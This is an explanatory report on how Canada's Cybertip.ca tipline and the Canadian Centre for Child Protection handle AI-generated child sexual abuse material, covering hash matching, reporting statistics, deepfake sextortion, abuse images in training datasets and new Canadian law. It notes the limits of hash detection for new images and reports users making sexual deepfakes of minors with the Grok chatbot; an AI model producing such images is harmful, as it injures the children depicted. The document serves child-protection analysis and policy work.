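# Cybertip.ca and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection on AI-generated child sexual abuse material

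## What is Cybertip.ca, and why is AI-generated material hard for its analysts?

Cybertip.ca is Canada's national tipline for reporting the online sexual exploitation of children. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity in Winnipeg, owns and operates it. The tipline opened in 2002 and has served the whole country since 2004, according to C3P's *About Cybertip.ca*. Much of its work concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images and videos that show the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. Recent Canadian sources write CSAEM, which adds the word "exploitation". Since about 2023, some of this material has come from AI models that generate or alter pictures. Hotlines find it hard to handle because their software recognises images that a person has already examined, and no one has examined newly generated images.

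### Who reports, and who pays

Most reports come from the public, including some victims. Federal law also requires companies that provide internet services in Canada to tell C3P about web addresses where CSAM may be publicly available. Since 2016, C3P has also been the designated agency under Manitoba's Intimate Image Protection Act for victims of the non-consensual distribution of intimate images (NCDII). In that role, it receives cases in which a classmate or former partner has passed a picture around, and some of those pictures are now AI fakes.

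C3P describes itself as a charity that relies on donations, but it is also a formal partner in the National Strategy on online child sexual exploitation. Public Safety Canada, the federal department for policing and security, leads the strategy, and the other partners are the Department of Justice and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The Government of Canada (2025) puts the strategy's cost at more than $27 million a year. It also announced $18.2 million for C3P through 2029, partly to help the charity meet rising demand. In December 2025 the department raised that contribution by $1 million, to $19,185,000 (Public Safety Canada, *Grants and Contributions*).

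### From a report to a referral

People reporting through the website can list several web addresses at once, and many do. According to C3P's *reports from public processed 2025*, the 17,342 reports of suspected CSAM in 2025 contained about 200,338 addresses, an average of nearly twelve per report. A single report can therefore give analysts many addresses to review.

An analyst first checks whether the content is what the sender says it is, then works out which country or police force has jurisdiction, which can depend on the location of the suspect, the victim or the company hosting the material. If the report may call for a police investigation, the analyst forwards it to a Canadian police service, a foreign hotline in the INHOPE network, or the RCMP's National Child Exploitation Crime Centre. Child welfare agencies also receive some reports. In 2024, C3P sent 2,729 reports to the RCMP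 centre and 310 to agencies in Manitoba, according to its *Reports From the Public Processed in 2024*. Under C3P's *Privacy Policy*, the receiving agency gets a copy of the report, the sender's IP address and any contact details the sender gave.

C3P argues in its *Cybertip.ca Process* leaflet that this sorting saves police time, because officers see only reports that fall within their territory and may need investigating, and two forces are less likely to work on the same information. The leaflet gives 48 hours from submission as the time for forwarding a report. But C3P now tells people who file a report that analysts work on weekdays from 8:30 am to 4:00 pm Central time and that anything arriving later waits for the next business day. A report that arrives just after closing on a Friday would wait more than 64 hours before anyone opened it, so the 48 hours presumably means working days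 or dates from a different schedule.

Police referral deals with the people involved. Getting the picture off the internet is a separate job, and for that C3P uses Project Arachnid.

### How Project Arachnid recognises an image

C3P launched Project Arachnid in 2017 to search the web for CSAM and send removal notices to the companies hosting it. Cybertip.ca's analysts and staff at partner hotlines abroad classify images for the system. By 1 July 2026, it had processed more than 176 billion images and issued more than 141 million notices, according to C3P's *Project Arachnid*.

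Nearly all of that speed depends on hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from an image file. The same file always produces the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint.

1. An analyst examines an image and confirms that it is CSAM, or that it is harmful to the child in it even if it falls short of the criminal definition.
2. Software calculates the image's hash and stores it in a database.
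3. The crawler, a program that moves automatically from page to page, comes across an image somewhere on the web and calculates its hash.
4. The system compares the new hash with those in the database.
5. If it finds a match, C3P can send the host a removal notice without asking a person to judge the picture afresh.

The comparison can be exact or approximate. An exact hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it catches only identical copies. Perceptual hashing summarises how the picture looks, and its best-known version is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Pictures that look nearly alike get similar hashes, and the system counts two hashes as a match if they are close enough. This lets Arachnid recognise a known image after minor changes. C3P also offers companies free use of the database through a service named Shield, so they can check uploads before anyone else sees them.

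Each of these methods depends on the first step. Jacques Marcoux, C3P's director of research and analytics, explained the consequence in 2026 in Future of Good's *Canadian Centre for Child Protection warns of “growing wave” of online abuse*. C3P's staff divide the images the crawler finds into "known" and "unknown". A recently created picture has no fingerprint in the database, so the comparison finds no match. If the system flags such a picture as suspect, it goes into a queue for a person to review.

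This limit applies to any new image, whether it came from a camera or a model, and hotlines have worked with it since they began using hashes. AI increases the supply of new images. A camera can record only abuse that takes place, whereas a model can generate new images for as long as somebody runs it, and none of them has a hash in the database at first. Once an analyst has classified a generated image, the system can recognise later copies, but AI increases the number of images that analysts must view for the first time.

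### Three kinds of AI image

Analysts see at least three kinds of material made or altered with AI. Some images are wholly synthetic and do not depict any particular child, though researchers have found real abuse images in the data used to train some models. Others are ordinary photographs of real children that someone has used AI to make sexual. A third kind comes from models that individuals have trained to reproduce one particular child's likeness, so the output shows a recognisable child in fabricated scenes. Marcoux drew attention to this last practice in Future of Good and distinguished it from the use of public platforms.

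Altered photographs of a child and images from a model trained on a child's likeness are both deepfakes, realistic images that show a real person doing something they did not do. The child can be identified and may be in an analyst's own city. Hash matching offers little help, even when the original photograph is widely available online. A school portrait or holiday snapshot is not CSAM, so nobody has added its hash to a CSAM database, and the altered version has nothing to match.

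Canadian criminal law already covers all three. The Criminal Code's definition includes any visual representation, "whether or not it was made by electronic or mechanical means", that shows a person who is, or is depicted as being, under eighteen in explicit sexual activity. It also includes images whose main characteristic is the sexual display of a minor's body. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada read "person" in that definition to include imaginary people, so it also covers pictures of children who do not exist.

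Canada's CSAM provisions cover a child whose face appears in a sexually explicit deepfake. C3P's lobbying can give the opposite impression, because the charity has been pressing for changes to the Criminal Code that would make it an offence to distribute sexually explicit deepfakes. Its concern is a gap in a different offence, sharing intimate images without consent, which Parliament drafted with real recordings in mind and which has given weaker protection to adults whose faces appear in fakes.

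### Realism and the person who has to look

The law may treat AI-generated images and photographs alike, but investigators still need to tell them apart, because a photograph means that somebody abused a child and may still be doing so. Arachnid's crawler was built to find matches, and Future of Good reported that it cannot yet separate AI-generated images from authentic ones without human review.

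That is about the closest C3P has come to saying publicly how realism affects its analysts' work. Marcoux did not say how often a trained analyst can tell an AI-generated image from a real one, how long it takes to try, or how often analysts get it wrong. He did say that C3P treats an AI-generated image with the same severity and urgency as a real one. The policy makes sense given the uncertainty. If analysts set aside pictures that looked artificial, some would turn out to be photographs of children in danger, and that mistake is far worse than spending time on a fake. The policy also saves effort on removal notices, since the image should come down either way.

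AI-generated images still need an analyst's full attention. Analysts cannot quickly clear them from the queue on the ground that no child was present, and where a report may go to police, someone still has to ask whether there is a victim to find. The more convincing the image, the longer that question is likely to take to answer. This is an inference from how the system works, as C3P has not published a comparison of review times for AI images and photographs.

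### What C3P has counted

Marcoux described a "growing wave" of material and said it rose sharply about three years earlier, when AI tools became public, free and open-source. He gave no number, and the crawler could not have produced one by itself because it does not identify which images are AI-generated. His observation must therefore rest on what people saw as they worked through the queue. He is well placed to notice such a trend, but its size remains uncertain.

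C3P's published figures for Arachnid do not separate out AI-generated material. The system had flagged more than 126 million suspect images and videos for analysts by July 2026, but this is a running total since 2017 and does not show how many are still waiting for review. A network of 76 analysts at 18 organisations in 17 countries reviews them. Spread evenly, that would be roughly 1.7 million items each, but this average gives only a sense of scale because the membership has changed over the years and C3P does not say how many of the 76 are its own staff.

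In 2025, C3P's *Disrupting the worldwide spread of child sexual abuse material* put the total number of removal notices at nearly 50 million after eight years, and by the following July the total was above 141 million. The count is not evidence that AI caused the increase, because one picture on many sites can generate many notices, and hash matching produces notices most readily for old images that keep reappearing. A surge of new material would show up first in the review queue.

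The length of that queue is therefore the figure that would matter most, but C3P does not appear to have published a current one. *Project Arachnid*, C3P's 2021 study of how hosting companies respond to notices, gives the last available figure, a backlog of more than 32.8 million unassessed suspect images and videos. That was about six times the 5.4 million images the system had detected and verified over the three years the study covered. C3P said then that the system was detecting material far faster than the available staff could assess it.

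Those words predate the public release of the AI tools that Marcoux described. The shortage of reviewers was already severe when the only new images were ordinary photographs and videos, so it is hard to say how much of any present strain is due to AI. The earlier shortage also makes the worry more plausible, because a queue that people could not clear in 2021 would grow with only a little extra material. Future of Good reported that C3P has been considering ways to use AI in its own research, but C3P has announced no tool that would take over the judgement its analysts now make.

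### The federal money of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, C3P published the release "New Federal Funding Expands Child Protection Efforts" on its *Press & Media* page. Its one-sentence summary calls the money a "landmark contribution" that would let C3P "vastly expand its operations", but gives no dollar amount and doesn't mention AI-generated material or analysts. The funding seems to be part of that year's federal budget. The budget's security chapter, the Government of Canada's *A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026), lists safer online spaces and the protection of children among its new measures.

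An expansion on that scale could pay for more people to review images, but C3P could also spend a large grant on its other work, which includes supporting survivors, training teachers and helping in searches for missing children. There is some reason to think that spending on reviewers would help. The Government of Canada said in 2025 that federally supported police units investigating online child exploitation reported smaller backlogs once they could hire and train more staff and buy equipment, though those units handle cases that tiplines and others have already sorted.

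## How much AI-generated material has Cybertip.ca recorded?

C3P does not regularly publish a count of the AI-generated material that reaches Cybertip.ca, but it has occasionally given figures in alerts, press releases and testimony. Its figures for 2024 range from 7 cases to 9,000 images and videos. These are compatible because they measure different things.

### The "close to 4,000" figure

The most quoted number comes from *Fake Images Cause Real Harm*, an alert to parents that Cybertip.ca dates to 8 July 2024. The alert says the tipline had processed "close to 4,000" sexually explicit deepfake images and videos of youth in the past year. The footnote to that sentence reads "June 1, 2023 – March 31, 2024 n=2,678".

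If n has its usual meaning, the number of items counted, analysts processed 2,678 deepfakes in ten months. At that pace, they would process about 3,200 in a full year, a fifth fewer than the headline number. Cybertip.ca does not explain the difference.

One possibility is that n counts reports, which together contained nearly 4,000 images. That would be one and a half images per report, which looks low given that the average CSAM report in 2024 listed more than eight web addresses. If reports arrived at the 2024 rate, it would also mean that about one CSAM report in seven concerned deepfakes.

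C3P may also have had a more recent total and left an old footnote in place. The same "close to 4,000" appears in *Police and child protection agency say parents need to know*, a C3P release with Ontario police. The release announced lesson plans for June, so the "past year" probably ended around then. If that year ran from June 2023 to the end of May 2024, analysts would have processed about 1,300 deepfakes in April and May, or roughly 650 a month, compared with an average of 268 a month in the previous ten months. One large collection of images could cause such a jump, but C3P did not mention one. The figure of 2,678 in ten months is safer to use because it is the only one with dates.

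The release with Ontario police had no footnote, and the figure was soon given for a different period. In ALERT's *ICE warns parents of AI trend ahead of summer break*, an Alberta police unit told parents that Cybertip.ca had processed roughly 4,000 deepfakes "in 2024", but seven of the ten months in the original footnote fall in 2023.

### The figure of 9,000 for 2024

C3P has since given a much larger number for 2024. Its general counsel, Monique St. Germain, told MPs that Cybertip.ca processed 9,000 sexually explicit AI-generated images and videos of children and youth that year (House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights, *Evidence of meeting #24 for Justice and Human Rights*, 2026). She spoke on 15 April 2026 (the committee's official *Evidence*, 2026) about Bill C-16, which deals with the distribution of sexual deepfakes, and asked Parliament to address their creation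 too.

The figure of 9,000 is nearly three times 3,200 a year, but the two counts may not cover the same material. The 2024 alert counted deepfakes, which show real people, while St. Germain spoke of AI-generated images, which can also include pictures of children who do not exist. The two periods also overlap, since both include January to March 2024.

C3P has not said whether St. Germain's figure of 9,000 includes material from its Project Arachnid crawler, or whether the 9,000 are all different images. Cybertip.ca's staff evidently process some crawler material as well as reports from the public, because C3P's annual statistics on public reports exclude "all Project Arachnid reports processed by Cybertip.ca". If the 9,000 includes crawler material, the figure depends partly on how many images analysts had time to examine.

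C3P does not appear to have published an equivalent count for 2025. In its latest alert on the subject, in October 2026, C3P warned that offenders are increasingly making sexual deepfakes of teenagers to extort them, instead of tricking them into sending real pictures. Desai (2026) reported the warning in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* but did not say how many cases it was based on.

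C3P's 2025 survey of nearly 1,300 teenagers who had been sexually victimised online does not fill the gap either. The summary in the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *News Releases* (2025) covers private messaging, names Snapchat as the platform victims cited most, and gives no figure for AI images. A survey of this kind could show what share of victims had faced a deepfake, but not how common deepfakes are among teenagers in general, because everyone in the sample had already been victimised.

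### Cases that children reported themselves

C3P has published one AI count that can be compared across two full years. It comes from a release for Safer Internet Day 2026 and covers only NCDII reports that children in Canada made to the tipline. AI was involved in 7 of 436 such reports in 2024 (1.6%) and 19 of 527 in 2025 (3.6%). The total number of these reports grew by about a fifth.

The increase is only 12 cases, so a few reports make a large difference. If the true share had been the same in both years, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide 5 to 10% of the time. Even that calculation assumes that every report is independent, and reports from schools often won't be. If one student made fakes of a dozen classmates and each of them contacted Cybertip.ca, that incident would account for the whole increase.

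The series shows that Canadian children are reporting AI fakes of themselves, and that in both years these were a small minority of the NCDII cases children brought to the tipline. It is a poor measure of how many children have had a fake made of them, because these cases are recorded only if the child knows the image exists and decides to report it to a national tipline.

It may also miss much of the sextortion that C3P warned about in October 2026. A blackmailer who threatens to spread a fake has not necessarily shared it, so analysts might not class the case as NCDII. St. Germain told MPs that Cybertip.ca receives an average of six sextortion reports a day, or about 2,200 a year. C3P has not published how many of them involve AI.

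This may be why C3P's staff describe such cases as more common than the series suggests. Lloyd Richardson, the charity's director of technology, told the Senate of Canada that the tipline "regularly receives reports" from children after others have shared deepfakes of them. Seven cases in a year is one every seven or eight weeks, and 19 is one every 19 days. Richardson may have been counting a wider group of cases or using "regularly" loosely.

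### What the annual totals contain

Cybertip.ca also publishes yearly statistics on the reports it receives from the public. The 2024 figures come from C3P, and the 2025 figures come from Cybertip.ca's *Reports from the public in 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from the public | 29,505 | 28,116 |
| Reports of CSAM | 22,950 | 17,342 (online only) |
| Web addresses in those reports | 197,404 | about 200,338 |
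| Average addresses per CSAM report | 8.6 | 11.6 |

The 2024 table has no separate row for AI-generated material, and the notes on the 2025 categories do not mention one. An AI-generated image reported in either year would normally be counted in the CSAM row, alongside photographs.

The apparent 24% fall in CSAM reports is not reliable evidence of a real decline, because Cybertip.ca changed its categories for 2025 and warns that they are not directly comparable with earlier years. It now counts reports of CSAM online separately, and a single report can fall under several types of incident. The total number of reports, which does not depend on those categories, fell by about 5%.

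David Rabsch, Cybertip.ca's director, gave a different impression in March 2026, when he described a "drop off in '24 and another increase in '25" in Global News' *Canadian police report massive jump in online child sexual exploitation* (2026). He had just mentioned luring and sextortion, so he may have meant those offences rather than the total.

The 2024 table lists 271 NCDII reports, although C3P counted 436 from children alone and adults can report NCDII too. The numbers probably differ because of how analysts classified reports. The table's eight incident types add up to exactly 29,505, so each report went under only one heading. If a child reported that someone had lured her into sending a picture and then shared it, an analyst might have filed the case under luring. Other cases could have gone under CSAM, since an intimate image of a minor is often CSAM as well. A later search for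 every report that involved NCDII would then find more than 271. C3P has not confirmed this explanation.

### Reports, addresses, images and victims

Suppose a boy makes five fake images of one classmate and posts them on two websites. She and her father each send Cybertip.ca a report listing both addresses. The tipline now has two reports and four listed addresses, two of them duplicates, for five images of one victim. If the police open a file, they will probably record one incident.

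A single address can lead to a page with hundreds of images, and the same image can appear at hundreds of addresses. A wholly synthetic image may have no identifiable victim. Dividing the 9,000 AI images by the 197,404 addresses gives 4.6%, but this is not AI's share of what the public reported in 2024, because nobody knows how many images those addresses contained or how many of the 9,000 came from them.

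The difference in units also explains why C3P counted 9,000 AI images but only 7 AI cases in the same year. The 7 cases are reports from children in Canada about a particular offence, while the 9,000 images are individual files, many of which may have no connection with Canada. About 44% of the reports in 2024 had an international origin, a category that includes people abroad who are worried about a child's exploitation.

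Police figures use another unit, the incident. In *Online child sexual exploitation*, a statistical profile for Statistics Canada, Savage found 488 police-reported incidents of NCDII with a victim under 18 in 2024. This is the third total for much the same offence in that year, after 271 and 436.

Savage also compared Cybertip.ca and police data on luring, the offence of contacting a child online for a sexual purpose. Between 2018 and 2024, luring reports to Cybertip.ca rose by 1,135%, from 220 to 2,717, while police-recorded incidents rose by 137%. Savage cautions against treating the tipline's reports as a measure of the number of victims or police investigations. The same caution applies to AI images, for which Canada has no series of police data to compare with C3P's numbers.

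### Are AI cases rising?

The amount of AI-generated material is probably increasing, though C3P's numbers cannot show how fast. Its image counts rose between 2023 and 2024, but the doubts about definitions described above apply to them. The number of AI cases among children's NCDII reports rose between 2024 and 2025. Neither comparison is strong evidence on its own.

People outside C3P have seen the same trend. In the 2024 release, Detective Staff Sergeant Tim Brown of the Ontario police strategy on child exploitation said his colleagues were seeing more reports of AI-generated CSAM. Savage describes an increase in such content in cases reaching the RCMP's national centre. Hotlines abroad noted a marked rise during 2025, according to INHOPE's *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026), although that category also includes animation and other computer-generated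 images, some of them legal. Because these observers work with different material and have little reason to make the same mistake, the direction of the trend is fairly certain.

Cybertip.ca's total reports fell between 2024 and 2025, but AI-generated material could still have grown quickly within that total. The tables have no separate line for AI material, so there is no way to check.

Several things would make the recorded numbers too low. Some victims never learn that a fake of them exists, and others are too ashamed or frightened to report one. Analysts may also mistake a realistic fake for a photograph, and Desmarais (2026) reported in *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* that investigators are finding the two harder to tell apart. C3P has published no error rate, but as a hypothetical example, if analysts recognised 90% of AI images one year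 and 60% the next, the recorded count could stay at 9,000 while the actual number rose from 10,000 to 15,000. This error should affect the NCDII series less, because a child usually knows whether she posed for the picture.

Limited staff can lower a count too. Police recorded 12,978 CSAM incidents in 2024, 24% fewer than the 17,160 recorded in 2023. Savage warns against reading such changes as a fall in the crime itself, partly because the figures leave out cases still waiting for an investigator. Many police services could not investigate everything the national centre sent them because cases, including those with AI content, were growing in number and complexity. Cybertip.ca's figures are for images "processed", so a backlog there could also reduce its count.

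Other errors can make the increase look larger than it is. An analyst who has come to expect fakes may label a real photograph as AI-generated, or start labelling AI images that colleagues would have left unmarked a year earlier. Publicity also brings in reports. C3P has issued two national alerts about deepfakes since July 2024 and has updated its guide for schools to cover AI, so more children and parents now know that Cybertip.ca takes these cases. Some of the 12 additional cases in 2025 may have come from children who would not have known where to report a year earlier.

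## What harm does C3P say these images do to real children?

C3P mainly argues that a sexual deepfake harms the child it shows even though nobody took a sexual photo of her. Its alerts to parents are about teenagers whose faces appear in fakes. It has also found pictures in AI training data of children whose abuse C3P or police already knew about.

### The warnings to parents

The July 2024 alert that gave the "close to 4,000" figure also covered distress, harassment and blackmail. Cybertip.ca told parents that victims may have lasting anxiety and depression and become preoccupied with searching for their own images. Publishing an image makes the victim's embarrassment worse, and the harm can continue for as long as people share it.

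Cybertip.ca's footnote for that description cites a 2021 C3P publication, *Online Sexual Victimization: Picking up the Pieces*, which came out before AI image tools were widely available. C3P was therefore mostly applying what it had learned from other victims of online abuse. That seems reasonable, because a classmate who sees a convincing fake may believe it, and the girl in it still has to sit next to him in class. But the harm could differ, because a deepfake victim can truthfully say that the picture isn't of her, which may comfort some children and not others. C3P has not published a comparison of the two groups.

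The same alert described offenders using deepfakes in sextortion to trick teenagers into sending real nude pictures or performing on a livestream. Offenders also threatened to send the fakes to a victim's followers. They overwhelmingly demanded money from boys, while they more often demanded more images from girls.

Cybertip.ca said in its alert of 5 October 2026 that offenders who make fakes instead of coaxing out real pictures often needed only a profile photo. Desai reported that many of the teenagers who contacted Cybertip.ca had paid to stop the images spreading. Cybertip.ca also said that offenders seemed to favour private spaces that parents find hard to monitor. In C3P's survey of teenage victims, about nine in ten had experienced harm through private messaging.

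Neither alert gives a rate of harm. Analysts based the warnings on reports, and teenagers who write to a tipline may be in more trouble than those who block the sender and tell nobody. Still, victims themselves sent 26% of all Cybertip.ca reports in 2025, according to C3P's *New made-in-Canada online safety bill an important step towards safeguarding children online*.

### What AI changed about sextortion

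Blackmail with faked images began before the current AI tools. In an alert published before October 2021, Cybertip.ca warned that offenders were superimposing young people's faces on sexual photos and videos, then demanding money or gift cards. In its example, a stranger video-called a victim, recorded the call and edited the victim's face into a sexual video.

That offender needed the victim to answer a video call, so Cybertip.ca advised teenagers not to answer video calls from strangers and to keep the camera off until they knew who was calling. A teenager who did both was fairly safe from that scheme. In 2026 the offender may not need any contact before making the fake, and the advice has shifted to keeping accounts private and being careful about which photos families post. This protects less well, since a teenager has little control over a picture that a friend or a hockey club has put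 online.

AI probably also lets one offender threaten more people, because each fake takes less time and skill to make. C3P has not measured that effect. Its advice to people who are threatened has hardly changed since 2021, when it told families to stop all communication, keep the messages as evidence, report the case, and never pay or send more pictures, because neither would help.

C3P gave an average of ten sextortion reports a day in 2023, and Cybertip.ca put the average at six in November 2026. The drop had happened by 2024, for which *Raising Awareness About Sextortion*, by the youth charity YouthLink Calgary, also gives six a day, or more than 2,300 in the year. If AI had caused a surge in sextortion, the number of reports might have risen. YouthLink Calgary tells its readers that cases increase every year with the rise of AI images, but these averages do not support that claim.

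C3P also cites a 300% increase in sextortion reports between 2020 and 2025, which is consistent with the later fall. If reports averaged six a day in 2025, they averaged one and a half in 2020, and rose steeply to 2023 before dropping. Much of the growth therefore came before or just as AI tools became common. C3P's home page gives the same five-year increase for luring, so one of the figures may be a mistake, or the two offences may have grown at the same rate.

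All of this is consistent with the October alert. The share of cases involving a fake could have grown while the total fell, and teenagers may have become less willing to report, or more likely to go straight to police or a platform. But the averages don't support the stronger claim that AI has made sextortion more common in Canada. C3P has shown a change in method that puts teenagers at risk even if they never sent anyone a sexual picture.

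### Classmates in Winnipeg

In December 2023, sexual deepfakes of girls at a Winnipeg school, made by altering ordinary pictures of them, circulated online. The case helps explain C3P's argument because the usual advice to teenagers, not to send nude pictures, would not have helped these girls, who had taken no sexual photos.

Unlike most sextortion victims, the victim of a school deepfake may also know the person who made it. She may share a classroom with him and with others who have seen the picture, so she can't avoid them by blocking them, as she could a stranger abroad. The image may stay on their phones after it is removed from a website. In its 2024 release with Ontario police, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said such incidents were rising in schools across the country. Noni Classen, its director of education, said the damage to victims was "very real" even if the images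 were faked.

C3P's main response for schools is teaching. Its Kids in the Know programme introduces deepfakes in grade seven, when most pupils are twelve or thirteen, and the 2024 release added lessons for grades nine to twelve. C3P also suggests "what if" questions for parents to discuss with their child in Cybertip.ca's guidance, *AI and Deepfakes*. Some prepare a possible victim, such as who the child could turn to if someone made a sexual picture of them. Another, meant for a possible offender, is what the child would do if a friend thought it would be funny to make AI pictures of someone else.

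### Should child abuse law apply to teenagers who make deepfakes?

That friend would be proposing a serious crime under Canada's CSAM provisions. In its warning to parents about the law, Cybertip.ca mentions no exception for minors who make such images.

Lara Karaian of Carleton University questions the use of child abuse law against young people who make deepfakes. Her objection has considerable merit. Parliament wrote these offences with adults who exploit children in mind, and a fourteen-year-old who fakes a picture of a classmate may be cruel, showing off or barely thinking. Charging him with a child sexual abuse offence gives him a label that suggests something quite different, and the label may follow him after the incident is over for everyone else.

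Young people are also often the ones accused. According to Statistics Canada (2026), 38% of people accused of an online child sexual exploitation offence in 2024 were aged 12 to 17, and the median age of those accused of sharing intimate images without consent was 14. These figures cover all such offences, few of which may have involved AI, but they do mean that in practice a rule about intimate images applies largely to young teenagers.

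The first argument for keeping the criminal law available is that victims may need it. The harm C3P describes does not depend on the age of whoever made the picture, and a girl whose school ignores the incident may have only the police to turn to. The police can also find out who has copies. Some teenage offenders act deliberately, and a seventeen-year-old who blackmails strangers for money is hard to distinguish from an adult who does the same.

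Most of C3P's guidance is about conversations with children rather than punishment, and the legal warning takes up a short paragraph. At a parliamentary hearing in 2024, a member asked Monique St. Germain of C3P how to teach young people about consent. She called education "always a critical component" and said young people should understand the consequences of creating or sharing such images. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she then said the platforms were the reason young people could do these things.

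C3P and Karaian may therefore disagree less about an ordinary classroom case than about what the law should threaten. The law can treat a deepfake of a child as CSAM, so that companies must take it down, without the child who made it being prosecuted. Prosecutors can decline to charge, and Canada sentences 12- to 17-year-olds under a separate statute, the Youth Criminal Justice Act. Karaian's objection still applies to that compromise, because a teenager's future would depend on the discretion of individual police officers and prosecutors. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the threat of a child abuse charge deters fourteen-year-olds, and C3P has offered no evidence about that.

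### Survivors whose images are in AI datasets

C3P is also concerned about harm to people who were abused before any AI was involved. Developers train AI models on huge collections of pictures from the web, and some of those collections contain photographs of real abuse. Survivors already live with knowing that strangers trade their images. When those images are in a dataset, researchers and companies have been copying them too, mostly without knowing it.

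The best-known finding concerns LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images that developers used to train popular image generators. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it, mainly by hash matching, without looking at the pictures themselves. They reported matches to NCMEC, the American clearing house, and C3P confirmed them where possible, as described in the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The full study listed 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. People sometimes quote the larger number as if every entry had been confirmed.

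Even 3,226 is fewer than one in a million of the dataset's entries, though the count is probably too low because hash matching misses most unclassified images. The study shows that image generators were trained on material that included abuse images. It does not show how much those images contributed to what a generator can produce, or that any particular fake resembles a particular survivor. Evidence that offenders deliberately re-create known victims comes from other sources, chiefly the IWF.

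In October 2025, C3P published *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, its own analysis of NudeNet, a smaller collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult sites. Staff used image matching and then reviewed the results by hand. They found nearly 680 images that they knew or suspected to be CSAM or other harmful material showing minors. More than 120 of these showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors.

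That is about one image in a thousand, a far higher share than in LAION-5B, though the two searches used different methods. The 680 images include both known and suspected material, and some may not meet the legal definition, so they are not all confirmed to be criminal. The count could also be too low, because C3P did not search for abuse images it had never seen before. The figure of 120 is more certain, and more important for survivors, because it refers to children who had already been identified or whose images were already known.

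Unlike LAION-5B, which was used to train image generators, NudeNet was used to train detectors, software that recognises nudity so that platforms can filter it. C3P's finding is therefore not evidence that NudeNet helped anyone create CSAM. The harm comes from the copying of the dataset, which had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a detector trained on it. Of the 50 that staff examined, 13 had used the dataset itself and 29 had relied on the detector, which researchers could do without ever having the images.

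The website offering NudeNet removed the identified pictures after C3P sent a notice, but this did not affect copies people had downloaded over the previous six years. C3P's Lloyd Richardson called the problem "largely preventable". C3P wants those who distribute or use a dataset to check it for CSAM, with help from organisations that can verify images, and it wants university ethics boards to ask where training data came from. Checking for known images is realistic because their hashes already exist, but checking for unknown ones would need human reviewers.

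### Grok and the call for a regulator

In January 2026, users of the social network X were using its AI chatbot, Grok, to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including minors. A school case usually involves one maker and a few victims. With Grok, the same company supplied both the tool and the network where people posted the results, so how easily anyone could do this depended on its safeguards.

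Punishing individual users does little about that. While the images were in the news, the internet lawyer Maanit Zemel argued that the government's pending criminal bill left a critical gap because it would not hold platforms accountable (The Wire Report, *Bill C-16 won't hold platforms accountable for online harms, lawyer says*, 2026).

C3P wants a regulator with power over the companies, and its support for online safety legislation predates Grok. In 2024 it backed the Online Harms Bill, which would have created such a regulator. C3P's *New Online Harms Bill is Critical to the Online Protection of Children* called the bill's introduction "a historic day". The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. C3P used the same phrase in June 2026 for the bill's successor, Bill C-34.

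### Bill C-16 is law

Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, became law on 18 June 2026, and most of it took effect on 18 July. It extends the offence of sharing intimate images without consent to sexual deepfakes and makes it a crime to threaten to share them. The maximum sentence rises from five years to ten. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), the act also makes it an offence to threaten to distribute CSAM and ensures that the child luring offence covers sextortion.

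For children, the threat offences matter more than the rule on sharing, because distributing a sexual deepfake of a minor was already a CSAM offence. Prosecutors could already charge a blackmailer with extortion, but they now have an offence that specifically covers the threat. The wider intimate-image offence may also bear on Karaian's objection. The Department of Justice says the old version did not apply to deepfakes, while a House of Commons report said it might if the person was, or appeared to be, under 18. The new version clearly does apply, so prosecutors can choose to use it against a teenager who shares a fake of a classmate and avoid the language of child abuse.

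The department's summary of the new offence mentions sharing and threats but not creating deepfakes, which St. Germain had wanted the offence to cover. That omission mainly affects adults, since making CSAM is already a crime.

The changes to mandatory reporting are not tied to the July date, and cabinet must set a separate one. The changes will require internet companies to keep data connected with a report for 12 months instead of 21 days, which gives investigators a much better chance of finding it intact. They also make clear that social media and other online platforms have to report. New regulations could require all mandatory notifications to go to a single police body, which would have to publish annual reports. Companies now send web addresses to C3P, so moving to a single police body might reduce what Cybertip.ca receives, depending on how cabinet writes the rules.

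In the Government of Canada's *Canada restores mandatory minimums to keep kids safe from predators* (2026), Lianna McDonald, C3P's executive director, called the act "a major step" for children's rights and safety. She said online sexual violence against children was becoming more frequent and more intense.

### Bill C-34 is still in committee

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, and it includes the regulator C3P wants. The bill would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them (Government of Canada, 2026). In its statement, C3P welcomed the independent regulator and the duty to remove CSAM, but gave most prominence to delaying access to social media until age 16.

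That last measure is among the most contested. As the bill stands, large platforms would have to bar under-16s until the commission approved the platforms' safety plans, and the commission might not be running when the ban began. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised MPs to postpone the ban until the commission could vet the plans. A blanket ban is also vulnerable to a freedom of expression challenge, according to the blog. On 5 December 2026 the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to take up amendments in the new year.

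For deepfakes, the removal duty and the chatbot rules look more useful than the age limit. Keeping younger teenagers off social media would leave fewer profile photos for offenders to take, but it would not protect a sixteen-year-old, or a child whose parents post the pictures. The chatbot rules could apply to a service like Grok, but they would be much less effective against someone running a model on a home computer, because no company operates it.

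## How do C3P's findings compare with those of the IWF and NCMEC?

Cybertip.ca records far fewer reports than its British and American counterparts. It received 28,116 reports from the public in 2025. That year the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that finds and removes CSAM, confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States received 21.3 million reports through its CyberTipline. Much of the difference comes from who sends the reports and what each organisation counts as a report.

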